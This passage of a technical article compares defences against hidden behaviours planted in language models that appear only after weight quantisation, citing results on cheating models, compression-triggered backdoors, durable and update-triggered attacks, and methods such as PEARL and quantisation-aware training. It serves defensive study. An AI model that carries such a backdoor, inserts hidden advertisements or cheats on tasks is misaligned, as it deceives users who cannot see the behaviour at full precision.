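| None (cheating model) | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 1.3% | 40.8% |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of showing examples, failed when used alone and nearly halved the model's accuracy. However, it reduced cheating from 70.3% to 6.6% on the larger GPT-OSS-20B. These models misbehaved at full precision, so their trainers could see the problem and measure progress. A user can do neither when the behaviour appears only after compression.

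Fine-tuning can switch on a hidden behaviour, as it did in the models that Bakman and colleagues built. A user who fine-tunes as a defence therefore needs to test the model again after compression.

### Keeping the weights small

Egashira and colleagues suggested that developers could make the attack harder by training models to have smaller weights. They based this on their comparison of Phi-2 and StarCoder-1b but did not test the idea.

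Making every weight smaller wouldn't help by itself, because the rounding intervals shrink in proportion. Halving all four weights in the earlier toy block (0.80, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.05) also halves its scale, so each weight still rounds to the same allowed value. Shrinking the largest weight relative to the rest would help. If training reduced the 0.80 to 0.40 and left the other weights unchanged, the intervals would be half as wide, and an attacker would have half as much room to adjust those weights.

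The most common method, weight decay, shrinks every weight by the same percentage at each step, so it doesn't directly change these proportions. Penalizing the largest weight in each block would target them more directly.

Even much narrower intervals may not be enough. In Qwen2.5-3B, the intervals under LLM.int8() are a tenth as wide as under NF4, yet the planted insecure code was almost equally common in both formats. The method also depends on the publisher's cooperation, because a malicious publisher can put large weights back, as in the attack that noise can't stop. Users can't safely remove those weights without repairing or retraining the model.

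### Adding noise during training

Noise added once before compression changes the weights and leaves the model to cope. If a developer adds fresh noise at every training step, the model can adapt to it. For small noise, the average loss during this training is roughly

L(w) + ½σ²(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ),

where L(w) is the loss without noise and the second term is the damage from one-off noise described earlier. Training with noise includes this damage in the quantity it minimises, so it favours weights that tolerate small changes.

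Suppose training could end at either of two settings of the weights, and σ is 0.02.

| Setting | Loss without noise | Total curvature | Average loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.10 | 400 | 0.18 |
| Flat | 0.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

If a user adds noise after ordinary training, which selects the sharp setting, the loss rises to 0.18. Training with noise selects the flat setting, where the same noise increases the loss by only a quarter as much.

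*Taming Sensitive Weights* (Wang and Yang, 2025) applies this idea to the weights most sensitive to rounding, adding random changes to them while fine-tuning a small set of parameters. The simplest form of rounding then performed as well as the more elaborate GPTQ on a 4-bit LLaMA2-7B. Wang and Yang aimed to preserve ability after compression, not to remove planted behaviour.

Random noise almost never resembles the coordinated shift in weights that activates the backdoor, so training with noise may never encounter the behaviour it would need to remove. A model that tolerates random changes may also fail to resist planted ones. Hong and colleagues trained an AlexNet classifier to be unusually sensitive to changes in its weights, and it still lost only 0.2 points of accuracy at 8 bits. Their attack, by contrast, cut accuracy from 81.2% to 22.3%. The attack usually made models more sensitive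 to weight changes, but sometimes made them less sensitive.

Quantisation-aware training is a more promising defence. It includes the effect of rounding in the training loss, so the model learns to work well after compression. If a language model inserts advertisements into ordinary answers once it is rounded, training on the user's clean examples will penalise them. Ordinary fine-tuning measures errors at full precision, where the advertisements don't appear. Quantisation-aware training loses this advantage if the behaviour needs a trigger that is missing from the user's data.

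That argument still has to be tested by experiment. Attackers can also use quantisation-aware training, as Hong and colleagues did when they built their attack by reversing its aim.

### Training that resists tampering

Some developers try to make a model's safety training hard to remove. Vaccine, a method from 2024, disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training so that the model learns to stay safe when they shift. To build tamper-resistant safeguards, developers repeatedly simulate harmful fine-tuning and adjust the weights until that fine-tuning has little effect.

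If robust training worked reliably, it could hinder an attacker who plants a behaviour in an honest developer's model, because the attacker's first stage is the harmful fine-tuning that these methods try to block. But He and colleagues note that these defences are designed against adversarial fine-tuning. The defences don't address rounding, and they can't help if the attacker trained the model from the start.

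He and colleagues studied the related problem of how to keep a known behaviour from returning after it is removed. Their method, PEARL, starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. It reduced cheating to 1.6% in Qwen3-4B and 2.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, with higher accuracy than the other methods. In most settings, it was also the best at preventing the behaviour's return when the team trained the models further, either on the original bad examples or on unrelated reasoning problems. In Qwen3-4B, however, plain fine-tuning held up better against extensive retraining on the cheating examples.

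A model whose safe behaviour survives further training may still lose it when compressed, because rounding changes the weights differently than training does. Training a model to resist change can also preserve harmful behaviour. The durable attack of Dong and colleagues is in effect tamper-resistant training for a backdoor, and Bakman and colleagues similarly simulated updates during training to make models turn harmful after a later update.

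### The methods side by side

| Method | Who must act | Cost | Evidence against hidden behaviour | Known failures or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise before compression | User | No data or training; sometimes a few points of ability | Removes most planted behaviour from language models at σ = 0.001 | Very large weights; many 4-bit classifiers; attacks that use activation rounding |
| Fine-tuning before compression | User | Clean data, much more memory, some skill | Removed one classifier backdoor completely; weakened two attacks on language models | Short runs against the durable attack; retraining only the last layer; can weaken safety training |
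| Training against a known behaviour | User or developer | Matching examples, training and skill | Worked on behaviour visible at full precision | Requires knowing what to remove; a poor choice of method can damage the model |
| Keeping weights small | Developer | Changes to the original training | One comparison of two models; no direct test | A malicious publisher can ignore or reverse it |
| Noise during training | Developer or user | Data and training | Improves ability after rounding; untested against planted behaviour | May never encounter the behaviour |
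| Quantisation-aware training | Developer or user | Data and training that simulates rounding | Untested as a defence | Unlikely to remove triggers missing from the data; attackers can reverse its aim |
| Tamper-resistant training | Developer | Extra training that simulates attacks | Aimed at harmful fine-tuning, not rounding | Users can't verify it by questioning the model; can't bind a malicious publisher |
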